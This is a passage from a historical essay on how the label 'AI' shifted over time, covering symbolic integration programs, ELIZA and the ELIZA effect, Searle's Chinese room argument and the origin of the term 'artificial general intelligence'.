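Allen Newell raised a more basic objection when Moses lectured at Carnegie Mellon in February 1967. He asked Moses what he would do if he were lost in a forest. Moses answered that he would search if he had to, but would use a better method if he knew one. Newell wanted a theory of what people do when they don't know the answer, and SIN offered little help with that because it nearly always had a method for the problem it was given.

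Moses defended his thesis on 1 September 1967. A minute or two into Moses's summary, Minsky interrupted with "But that's not AI", and he said it again a few minutes later. The examiners sent everyone out and argued for about a quarter of an hour. They passed Moses on condition that he rewrite the second chapter, which attacked heuristic search, to bring it closer to then-current views of AI. The published thesis, *Symbolic Integration*, accordingly introduces SIN as a heuristic program.

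This account of the quarrel comes from one man, who wrote it forty years later and misremembered a Friday as a Monday. If he has the words right, one of the founders of AI refused to call a program AI because of its method, before the program had become familiar or useful to anyone. Moses's chapter had provoked the founder, so he may have been rejecting the chapter's philosophy more than the program.

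Minsky had a reasonable case. He had supervised SAINT because calculus was a convenient proxy for problem solving in general, and a program that succeeded through special knowledge of calculus revealed less about that. According to Moses, Minsky later complained that knowledge-based systems handled only narrow and highly structured subjects. But SAINT had been just as narrow, and SIN met Minsky's own definition of AI at least as well as SAINT did, since that definition depends on the task and not on the method.

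### From a decision procedure to ordinary software

In 1969 and 1970 the mathematician Robert Risch outlined an algorithm that either finds an integral in terms of the usual functions of calculus or proves that none exists. SAINT could not prove this, so when it failed, nobody could tell whether it had missed a solution or there was none.

Risch built on work that Joseph Liouville had begun in the 1830s. If an integral has an answer in terms of the usual functions, the answer can contain only functions already present in the problem, plus multiples of logarithms. The arcsine in SAINT's example counts as a logarithm because it can be written as one using complex numbers. A program can therefore write down the form of the answer with unknown parts and check whether any choice of them works.

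If the integral of e^(−x²), the bell curve of statistics, had a formula, it would have the form a(x)·e^(−x²), where a(x) is a ratio of polynomials. Differentiating that gives (a′ − 2xa)·e^(−x²), so a′ − 2xa would have to equal 1. If a is a nonzero polynomial, 2xa has a higher degree than a′, so a′ − 2xa can't be constant. If a's denominator is zero at some point, a′ grows faster than 2xa near that point, so the two can't cancel. The integral therefore has no such formula. For x·e^(−x²), the equation is a′ − 2xa = x, which a = −½ solves.

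Nobody could have made Wang's complaint about SAINT in 1961, because Slagle had no known algorithm to overlook. G. H. Hardy, the leading British mathematician of his day, had conjectured in 1905 that no general method of integration was possible, and most mathematicians had left the problem alone since. Anyone who thought less of SAINT after 1970 because integration had turned out to be largely mechanical was responding to something discovered after the program was written.

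The algorithm did not eliminate all heuristics. Programmers needed about a decade to get it working satisfactorily, and research on it continues. Daniel Richardson also proved in the late 1960s that no algorithm can always tell whether an expression equals zero if the expression may contain π, ln 2, exponentials, sines and absolute values. Programs that simplify formulas constantly make such checks, so they must sometimes use heuristics, as Corless and colleagues point out. Software that few people now call AI therefore still uses some of the guesswork that once led people to call SAINT AI.

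Users' growing understanding of the programs also doesn't explain why integration stopped being called AI. The MIT slides describe SAINT as working the way people appear to, and Risch's method as provably correct but not understandable to users. If programs seemed unintelligent once people knew their steps, SAINT should have lost its standing as AI first.

SIN became part of Macsyma, a large system for algebra and calculus that MIT began building in the late 1960s with money from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In *Coded conduct*, a history of Macsyma's users, Dick (2020) describes the computer that ran it as one of the most popular on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The US Navy used Macsyma to analyse circuits in the Sidewinder missile, among hundreds of other jobs. NASA, the Department of Energy and the oil-services company Schlumberger helped pay for it.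 Maple and Mathematica later took over most of the market, and Corless and colleagues estimate that symbolic computation now has about a million dedicated users.

By then MACSYMA's builders had mostly stopped talking about AI. Martin and Fateman introduce it in *The MACSYMA System* as a system for "symbolic manipulation of algebraic expressions". In *Frontiers for Computer Algebra in AI*, Fateman (1992) later wrote that the hope of demonstrating artificial intelligence had helped to start computer algebra in the 1960s, but that its researchers turned away from AI in the 1970s and 1980s to work on algorithms, programming languages and user interfaces. Moses gave up AI research for some decades.

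So integration stopped being AI somewhere between SIN and the mature Macsyma, and it was Minsky and the builders who said so, not hostile critics. Some of the field had never been AI. Physicists and engineers had been writing algebra programs for their own purposes, and the specialists formed a committee on "symbolic and algebraic manipulation" in 1965, two years before Moses finished SIN. The break was also incomplete. Dick calls Macsyma an early expert system, meaning a program that encodes the knowledge of human specialists, and the MIT slides come from a course that teaches it as one of the origins of such systems.

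### Reading, listening and scheduling

Optical character recognition, which turns images of text into letters a computer can store, appears on most lists of techniques that stopped being called AI. Early machines compared each mark with stored shapes, and later programs learned the shapes from labelled examples. People who compile these lists tend to forget that the work began outside AI. David Shepard was selling reading machines in the early 1950s, before the field had a name, although he called his firm the Intelligent Machines Research Corporation.

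Speech recognition was more clearly an AI problem. From the 1970s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere made progress by treating it as a statistical problem. Their programs looked for the sequence of words that maximised the product of two probabilities: the probability that someone would say those words, and the probability that those words would produce the recorded sound. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound much alike, but people are more likely to say the first. A program can make this choice without knowing what either phrase means. Critics could have objected in advance that recognising speech doesn't require understanding it, because a typist can take down a legal argument without following it.

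By 1999 investors could trade shares by talking to a computer. The Christian Science Monitor's *Business sees a helping hand* asked whether this made the computer intelligent, and reported that most scientists thought it did not. Murray Campbell, who helped build the chess computer Deep Blue, said there was "a little more to intelligence than doing one thing well". But the article also quotes someone in the business saying "we're bringing artificial intelligence to bear" on many domains. The product was still called AI while experts denied that it was intelligent, so people can discount a technology's intelligence without relabelling it.

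The military scheduling program DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool) is a poor example of relabelling because its sponsor, DARPA, openly credited AI, though the public may never have heard of the program. US forces used DART in the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 to plan the transport of up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, it produced plans in hours that would have taken weeks by older methods, and DARPA stated that this one application had more than repaid thirty years of investment in AI.

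### Did AI only look like a failure?

If Pamela McCorduck's "odd paradox" holds, and AI researchers keep only the unsolved problems, the field will look less successful than it is. Suppose it starts with 100 problems and hands each one to another discipline once it is solved. After 60 successes, only the 40 unsolved problems will remain, and anyone who judges the field by those will conclude that it has achieved nothing.

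In the 2000s several people used this idea to defend AI's record. Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Wired* in 2002 that whenever researchers figure out a piece of AI, "it stops being magical" and people call it just computation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told CNN in 2006 that much advanced AI was in general use without being called AI, because people drop the label once something is useful and common enough. Michael Swaine, a computer journalist, wrote in 2007 that people often saw advances in AI as advances in some other field.

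All three were well placed to see the pattern, and integration partly supports them. But they do not say who drops the label, and the evidence points to people within the field, rather than outsiders belittling a machine, more often than one would expect. HPCwire (2000) reported that pattern recognition and machine learning had become so well understood that "AI purists" no longer considered them signs of intelligence. In the same article, Chuck Thorpe, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, said that whatever researchers understand "becomes its own field".

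Insiders also had practical reasons to avoid the name AI. In 1966 John Donovan, a young computer scientist seeking a post at MIT, told Moses that he would call himself a systems researcher, because MIT was hiring systems researchers and not AI people. The *New York Times* reported in 2005 that during the field's low point some computer scientists had avoided the term because they feared being seen as wild-eyed dreamers. Others had no reason to mention a method that everybody used. In an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2020), a man who had served on a conference's programme committee for thirty years recalled that authors gave less and less space to expert systems, just as they no longer mentioned writing a program in Fortran.

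Renaming also cannot explain AI's real failures. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 no machine could. In the summer of 1966, Minsky assigned an undergraduate and a few friends to build a computer vision system, and they did not meet their goals. Brooks wrote in *The relationship between matter and life* (2001) that people had labelled AI a failure for not living up to "grandiose promises". He attributed the disappointment to AI's failure to produce anything that one could mistake for a living thing for more than an instant. This explanation is quite different from the one he gave in *Wired* a year later, and it fits the early forecasts better.

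Eve Phillips's (1999) thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, whose title became a slogan for the renaming story, is also mostly about failure. It examines companies that sold expert systems and specialised AI computers in the 1980s. Phillips found inexperienced managers, products that did not work with customers' existing computers, firms that overlooked the rise of the personal computer, and unchecked expectations. In her account, the joke arose because so many projects failed that people in the industry stopped calling the successful ones AI. One of the companies, Symbolics, which became known for its decline, for a time held the licence for Macsyma, a successful descendant of SAINT.

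Phillips also describes how governments lost patience. James Lighthill's 1973 report to the British government criticised the country's AI laboratories so severely that funding collapsed for about ten years. American military funding fell in the late 1970s because the research had produced little of clear use to the armed forces. Japan's Fifth Generation project, begun in 1981 to make AI a reality by 1992, did not succeed as planned. The sponsors may have judged some of this work too harshly or too soon, but they judged it against what researchers had promised and did not raise the standard after a success.

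The history of the AI label looks more like changing fashion than steady decline. *Machinery of the Mind* records that software vendors at the main American AI conference in 1984 were proudly announcing that "Artificial intelligence has finally come of age". A panel at the same conference, "The Dark Ages of AI", opened with a warning, quoted in A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen*, that excessive expectations might end in disaster. The name then went out of favour, but not for long. In *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Winston summed up a 1997 briefing for executives as "AI is back", and Microsoft, General Electric and Disney were among the companies describing products that used it. Boyd (2005), in *Winning car needs no driver*, told newspaper readers that AI was "wired into almost every corner of modern society", at a time when its successes were supposedly no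 longer called AI. Even Swaine's article was titled "AI – It's OK Again!".

Since the 2010s, the AI label has spread to software that would not previously have carried it. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies and found no evidence in about 40 per cent of them that AI mattered to the product. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers for misleading claims about their use of AI. Techniques that had supposedly lost the label have also regained it. Google sells character recognition as part of Document AI, and Microsoft put its speech recognition under the Azure AI name in 2023. These cases are evidence against the claim that people always stop calling a technique AI once it becomes useful and common.

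The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, what counts as AI at any time depends largely on who gains from the name. A start-up seeking investment in 2019 had as much reason to use the name as Donovan had to avoid it in 1966. But a customer can buy an "AI" invoice reader without believing that it thinks, so the label's disappearance and return do not mean that people first raised their standard for intelligence and then lowered it.

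## ELIZA, 1966: the opposite error

People gave the Logic Theorist and the integration programs less credit as they learned more about them. ELIZA was a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, and people at first gave it far more credit than it deserved. Users typed ordinary English on a typewriter connected to a computer, and the program typed replies.

As Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), the program itself contained no knowledge of any subject. It followed a script, a separate list of words and rules, and scripts existed in English, Welsh and German. The script that made it famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who mostly turns patients' own words back to them. Weizenbaum chose therapy because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist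 says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes he has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats.

### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA read each sentence from left to right, looking for keywords. The largest script Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 of them. While reading, the program swapped pronouns, so that "you" became "I", "me" became "you" and "my" became "your". Keywords could have ranks, and the program tried the rules for the highest-ranked one in the sentence. Each keyword had decomposition patterns, which split the sentence into numbered parts. Each pattern had reassembly templates, which combined some of those parts with stock phrases to make a reply.

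One of Weizenbaum's examples is "It seems that you hate me". The DOCTOR script that Weizenbaum printed as an appendix handles it as follows:

1. Swapping the pronouns gives "It seems that I hate you".
2. The only keyword with rules of its own is the original "you". Its first pattern requires the words "I remind you of", and its second requires "I are", which is what "you are" becomes after the swap. Neither matches.
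3. The third pattern is (0 I 0 YOU), where 0 stands for any number of words. It matches, and splits the sentence into "it seems that", "I", "hate" and "you".
4. The first template for this pattern is "Why do you think I 3 you", where 3 stands for the third part. ELIZA types "Why do you think I hate you".

If the user repeats the accusation, the program uses the next template, "You like to think I 3 you – don't you". This rotation hides how few replies the program has.

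The word "hate" does not appear in the script. A user who typed "It seems that you blork me" would get "Why do you think I blork you". The keyword ranks can also produce a reply that misses the main point of a sentence. In "It seems that you hate my brother", "my" outranks "you" and the script marks "brother" as a family word, so the first reply, "Tell me more about your family", ignores the accusation.

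The program also had a small memory. When "my" was the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, ELIZA made an extra reply from that sentence and stored it. If a later sentence contained no keyword, the program usually typed something like "Please go on", but a counter sometimes made it use a stored reply instead. This produced the most impressive line in the conversation that Weizenbaum published. Early on, the user types that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program typed the question because "bullies" was not a keyword, though it looks like a therapist's insight. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, called any other continuity that readers saw in the conversation "entirely illusionary", since every other reply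 responded only to the sentence just before it.

### The recovered program

ELIZA's original code was lost for about fifty years. In 2021 Jeff Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers. Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running in December 2024 on a simulated IBM computer of the period (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). With the script from Weizenbaum's 1966 paper, it reproduced the published conversation except in two places, where the printout lacks a feature that the 1966 paper describes. This is good evidence that the published replies came from the program's rules and that Weizenbaum did not improve them by hand.

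The code shows that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in MAD-SLIP, although many people long believed he had used Lisp, the favourite language of AI researchers. A Lisp copy by Bernie Cosell had spread over the ARPANET and become the version that most researchers knew. The printout also contains a complete "teaching" mode, which the 1966 paper barely mentions. Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady, because a user could improve its language. But users did this by typing in new rules, and ELIZA learned nothing from conversation.

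The user's half of the published conversation is less reliable. Berry and Ciston (2024) found other versions in the archive, some with Weizenbaum's handwritten edits. In one from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, while in the published text it is her mother. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations, so the best-known example of somebody confiding in ELIZA may be a composite.

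### How people reacted

In the most famous story about ELIZA, Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum told this story in his 1967 paper, nine years before the book that made it famous, so he did not invent it for the book. Later writers have embellished it. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* has the woman ask for privacy in the middle of the published conversation, though Weizenbaum never said that the secretary was the person in that conversation.

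The story is weak evidence that she thought the program understood her. People want privacy when they write in a diary, though they don't think the diary understands them. New users of DOCTOR were also told to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role, so some of their apparent absorption was obedience. Many users were cooperating with ELIZA more than they were being fooled by it. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that they avoided questions that would confuse the program because they wanted to keep up the illusion.

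Some evidence suggests that people did misjudge ELIZA. Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many, or out of how many. In an interview that Berry and Ciston quote, he recalled that many psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, became "instant converts" and urged him to develop the program for treating patients. His collaborators at Massachusetts General Hospital were more cautious.

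There might be better evidence if Weizenbaum had run the experiments he planned. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA less as a conversation partner than as a tool for studying how people interpret machines. In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum proposed experiments such as making the program systematically worse to find when people stop believing in it, and he outlined more in an unpublished manuscript. The hospital researchers did use ELIZA to study conversation, and reported that its plausible replies often led to "dispute over the alleged intelligence of the computer", so evidently some people were not taken in.

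Weizenbaum grew more alarmed over time. In 1966 he saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program could seem to understand, because people increasingly based important decisions on computer output. A year later he still called DOCTOR "certainly fun". In 1976 he wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His earlier warning about decisions was better supported than this diagnosis, and it did not depend on anyone being deluded.

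The name "ELIZA effect" came later. Douglas Hofstadter gave the usual definition in 1995, as people's susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted" into words that computers string together. His simplest example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude. The definition assumes that we know how much understanding is warranted. This is easy to judge for a cash machine or for ELIZA, whose rules anyone can read, but harder for recent systems. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that ChatGPT seems designed to encourage the effect, but accepts that it is not a simple system like ELIZA. Calling a user's opinion of such a system an ELIZA effect therefore requires a separate argument about what the system can do.

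### Explaining ELIZA away

The paper that introduced ELIZA opens with a description of the AI effect. "It is said that to explain is to explain away," Weizenbaum wrote, and he thought this was truest in AI. A program may dazzle even experienced observers, but "its magic crumbles away" once somebody explains plainly how it works. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

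In 1962, four years before ELIZA, Weizenbaum published "How to Make a Computer *Appear* Intelligent", about a simple program that played five-in-a-row. He credited Minsky with the idea that observers who come to understand a seemingly intelligent program often feel slightly fooled and call it "merely mechanical". Weizenbaum drew a more hostile conclusion than Minsky had. He said that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people, and he suggested measuring the programmer's success as the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by how long they took to catch on.

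Pamela McCorduck later complained about critics who discounted every success, but Weizenbaum wanted his readers to discount ELIZA. He wrote that his paper was meant to cause just such a re-evaluation, and that "few programs ever needed it more". But in 1967 he described a new version of ELIZA that could store facts and calculate. Given the radius of a ball and asked for its area, the program asked whether a ball was a circle, then whether it was a sphere, and worked out the answer. Weizenbaum wrote that we feel understood when someone asks relevant questions and solves the problem we posed. By such criteria, he thought, his programs had "understood what they were being told", even though he had written them and knew exactly how they worked.

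### The two biases compared

Fluent behaviour triggers the ELIZA effect. People who reply sensibly usually understand what was said, so users take sensible replies from a program as a sign of understanding. The AI effect, in the form Weizenbaum described, begins when someone learns how the program works, though a wish to keep something unique to humans can also produce it.

We should expect the ELIZA effect in people who don't know how a program works and the AI effect in people who do, which fits Turing's 1948 remark about the observer who has found out the rules. Expertise in therapeutic conversation was not enough to stop some of the psychiatrists from overrating a program that imitated it. According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, one reaction that shocked Weizenbaum was the belief that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language.

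One person can show both biases in turn, overrating a program while it is mysterious and then dismissing it too completely once its workings are known. People can also think little of a program and still respond to it as if it were listening. The secretary may have done this, since she knew she was typing to a machine. What people say about whether a program understands them may therefore not match how they treat it.

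People can also give too little credit when they know nothing about the mechanism. In contests based on Turing's imitation game, judges sometimes mistake the hidden humans, called confederates, for machines, which is known as the confederate effect. At the 2003 Loebner Prize, two judges rated a woman "definitely a machine" and two rated a man the same way, with one judge doing both. Open Culture's *Before ChatGPT, There Was ELIZA* (2024) describes a later study in which participants correctly identified other humans in only 63 per cent of conversations. ELIZA did better in that study than the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

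The confederate effect, in which judges mistake people for machines, is the reverse of the ELIZA effect. It differs from the AI effect because the judges had not learned how a machine worked or changed their standards after one succeeded. They were expecting machines, which probably made ordinary human oddities look suspicious. A judge's verdict that a conversation partner is a machine is therefore only weak evidence that the partner lacks intelligence, because people sometimes receive the same verdict.

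### When a lower opinion is a correction

A user who admires ELIZA, reads its rules and then thinks less of it has followed the pattern of the AI effect, but the second opinion is the better one. The rules show not only that ELIZA has a mechanism but also where it will fail. For instance, a reader can predict that it will accept "blork" as readily as "hate". Weizenbaum judged understanding by whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, not by whether it can keep a conversation going. If a man says that he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, a listener who understands may infer that he is widowed or divorced. ELIZA could not make that inference because it discarded nearly everything it read. By contrast, learning how the Logic Theorist worked did not change the fact that it had proved 38 theorems, so anyone who then thought less of it needed some further reason.

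To some extent, Turing gave the critics' reason for discounting ELIZA before the program existed. Weizenbaum called people's belief that ELIZA was human "a striking form of Turing's test", but Gonçalves argues that Turing had excluded machines built specifically to pass. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a learning machine's experiences so that it took on a structure planned beforehand. A program whose author wrote all its replies is even further from what Turing had in mind, so critics could reject ELIZA without changing his criterion.

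It also matters when we first record someone's opinion. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a program understands English, raises this to 50 per cent after ten minutes of conversation, and returns to 1 per cent after reading the rules. Anyone who asks only after the conversation and again after the user reads the rules will see a sharp fall and may suspect bias. Someone who also asked at the start would see that the user had only reversed an increase that the conversation never justified. The user would go beyond the evidence by deciding that no program could ever understand English, because ELIZA's rules are not evidence about programs that work differently.

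ELIZA can also serve as a check on standards that are too generous. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses it to check standards for consciousness, rather than intelligence. The model estimates how likely a system is to be conscious under various views of what consciousness requires. From a starting probability of one in six, ELIZA ended with at most 3 per cent under every view. If ELIZA had scored highly under one of these views, a newer chatbot's high score under the same view would have been little evidence of consciousness.

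## Searle's Chinese room, 1980, and the words strong, weak, narrow and general

Joseph Weizenbaum held that a listener understands if it can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, which ELIZA could not do. By the mid-1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale had a program called SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) that could, within limits. It answered questions about short stories set in restaurants, including questions about events the stories left out.

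Lehnert's *What Makes Sam Run?* gives the example of a story in which John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and hands him a menu. He orders lobster, is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. When asked what John ate, SAM replied "Lobster", although the story never mentions eating. It also replied that John had paid the bill and had "probably" enjoyed the lobster.

Whereas ELIZA's scripts listed keywords and replies, SAM's script described what normally happens in a restaurant. When a story skipped steps between two events, the program filled them in from the script. It answered "why" questions by looking up the next goal in the script. Asked why the hostess gave John a menu, it replied "so John could order". When someone asked whether the waiter had given John the menu, SAM answered "no" and added that the hostess had. In the script every customer gets a menu but the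 person who brings it can vary, so the program treated the question as being about who brought it.

SAM could not work outside its script. It could not explain why John might order a hamburger rather than something else, and Lehnert admitted that recognising unusual events was far from solved. A program would have to know, for instance, that smoke from a wall is alarming but smoke from a steak house's barbecue pit is not. Schank nevertheless wrote in 1978 that SAM "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*.

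### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, set out to refute claims of this kind. He chose Schank's programs because he knew them best. He began by separating two views of what such programs show. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance by letting psychologists test their theories more rigorously. According to strong AI, a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind", and its program explains how people think.

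"Strong AI" and "weak AI" describe claims about programs, not their capability. A psychologist who uses SAM to test a theory of reading is doing weak AI, while a colleague who says the same program literally understands the story is defending strong AI. Searle had no objection to weak AI. He said in a note that he was not attributing the strong claims to Schank himself, and pointed instead to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. By his account, they had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as that of humans.

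Searle knew no Chinese. He imagined himself locked in a room, where the following happens:

1. He receives a batch of Chinese writing. The people outside call it a script, but he doesn't know that.
2. He receives a second batch, which they call a story, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, which they call questions, and more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. They call these symbols his answers, and the rules the program.
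4. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
5. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

Searle's English and Chinese answers look equally good to someone outside the room. But he knows that the English story is about a man and a burnt hamburger, while the Chinese one is squiggles to him. To answer in Chinese, he does everything a computer does when it runs the program. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it, but he doesn't.

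According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the room closely resembles Turing's paper machine of 1948, with Chinese in place of chess. Turing had left open whether the opponent or the person working the rules judges the machine correctly, and Searle sided with the person working the rules.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

Searle tried the argument on several AI researchers, who disagreed about what was wrong with it. Some at Berkeley told him that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. In their view, the man does the work of a computer's processor, and the system as a whole understands Chinese.

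Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Even if the man now contained a separate Chinese-speaking subsystem, Searle argued, it would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also objected that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, stomachs might understand things too, since one can describe a stomach as processing information.

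The memorising answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. Several philosophers have rejected this assumption. Jack Copeland observed that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve them ourselves. David Cole imagined asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle, so if anyone there understands the questions, it is somebody else. Searle's ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't show that nobody understands them.

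These objections show that the system's lack of understanding doesn't follow from the man's, but they don't show that the system understands anything. Searle thought the only reason to believe it did was that it gave the right answers, and he was disputing that right answers are enough.

At Yale, Searle heard a different reply. SAM could print "lobster" but had no contact with lobsters. If we put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols were connected to things in the world, it might learn what a hamburger is much as a child does.

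Searle first noted that the robot reply gives up part of strong AI, because it admits that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those the man inside hands back drive the motors, but he has not been told this. He is still matching shapes and understands nothing new. Defenders of the robot can answer that a symbol's meaning depends on its causal connection with things, whether or not the man knows about it. Searle's second point therefore has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply. His first point holds, because anyone who thinks the robot needs its camera to understand has abandoned the claim that handling symbols is enough.

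### A standard that behaviour cannot meet

Searle's example already included a perfect performance, so no improvement in what programs do could refute him. He wrote that the argument applied equally to ELIZA, to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which discussed and moved toy blocks in a simulated world, and to any other program that simulates human thought. Anyone who accepted it in 1980 had therefore rejected all such achievements in advance as evidence of a mind, and has not redefined anything by denying a mind to every successful program since. Someone who adopts the argument only after a program has passed the test they had set has changed their standard.

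*Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, an essay in the Nonzero newsletter, argues that large language models fatally undermine Searle's Chinese room argument. Their fluency alone could not undermine it, because Searle had already assumed a program that nobody could distinguish from a native speaker, so an objection based on language models has to concern what happens inside them.

Searle also did not reserve thought for human beings, unlike the people Larry Tesler had in mind. He said machines can obviously think, because we are such machines, and that an artificial one might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He considered it an empirical question whether other materials could provide those powers, like whether a chemical other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But he denied that running a program could be enough, whatever the machine was made of. He wrote that a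 simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no reason to think a computer simulating understanding would actually understand anything.

Searle could answer Marvin Minsky's point that brains have mechanisms too, because he objected to only one kind of mechanism, the kind that can be fully specified as rules for handling symbols by their shape. But he did not say which causal powers of the brain produce understanding, or how to test another machine for them, and this is partly why his standard stays fixed.

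In one passage Searle describes the AI effect and defends it. Some researchers had asked him to imagine a robot that behaves exactly like a person and whose computer simulates every synapse of a human brain. He agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit this robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, we would stop believing this and regard the robot as an ingenious dummy. Weizenbaum had also described how people think less of a machine once they learn how it works, but Searle gave his reason for doing so before anybody had built the robot.

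Searle also accused his opponents of changing their claim. Others at Berkeley had argued that AI need not be limited to digital computers, and that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever powers brains have. He replied that this trivialised strong AI by redefining it as "whatever artificially produces and explains cognition", and that the original claim was interesting because it was precise enough to be wrong.

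In 1980 Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. By 2010 he was describing the conclusion as one about consciousness and intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the original argument does not directly support this shift, since one might hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness. The shift broadened his conclusion but did not require machines to perform better than before.

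Because no machine achievement can refute Searle's argument, the argument can't predict any achievement either. Searle would have no reason to be surprised if a program did every job that people do. The Chinese room therefore doesn't support the claim that computers will fail at some task, or that a success was smaller than it looked.

### Strong AI becomes human-level AI

Many people later used "strong AI" differently from Searle, to mean a machine with roughly human breadth of ability. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it in about this sense and contrasted it with "narrow AI". This contrast is about how many kinds of task a system can handle, whereas Searle's was about whether a program could have a mind.

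If strong AI in Searle's sense were true, SAM might literally understand stories about restaurants and still be an extremely narrow program. Conversely, if Searle is right, a machine could match people at everything and understand nothing. "Strong AI is impossible" can therefore be a philosophical claim about programs or a forecast about engineering, and evidence for one need not support the other.

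Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, disliked the term "strong AI" for two reasons. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of existing systems and a poor description of a chess player as strong as Deep Blue. Searle had also already given the phrase a specific meaning. Goertzel summarizes that meaning slightly inaccurately, as the view that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume it has one. That is closer to Turing's position. Searle attacked the claim that the right program is enough to produce a mind.

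"Narrow" is often a fair description. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* calls Deep Blue and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, narrow examples of superhuman intelligence. IBM built Deep Blue, so it had no motive to belittle it. The description means that these systems outperform everyone at their own task but can't do much else.

"Narrow" becomes a dismissal when someone uses a system's limited scope to discount what it did within that scope. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the AI researcher Drew McDermott judged it unintelligent because it was narrow, which follows only if intelligence requires breadth. A person may well believe that, but then the match was never a suitable test, and it would have been better to say so beforehand. Applying the word selectively is also suspicious, as Minsky seems to have done with knowledge-based programs and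 SAINT.

### Who introduced "artificial general intelligence"

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that this hoped-for technique of building things atom by atom could set off an arms race, and that advanced AI could do so with or without it.

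Gubrud's definition had three parts. The systems would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs human intelligence, from running a mine to planning a battle. Because he cared about whether the systems could replace people, he stated that they need not be conscious, which sets aside Searle's question completely.

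Few people noticed the phrase. In about 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at and above the human level. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel knew it would be too controversial because it implied that everybody else's AI was not real. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but preferred it to the alternatives and began using it widely. Somebody told him about Gubrud's paper a few years later.

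The people who popularised the distinction between narrow and general AI were thus enthusiasts for thinking machines, not critics trying to play down a success. Like the critics, though, they thought the existing programs fell short of what the word "intelligence" had led people to expect.

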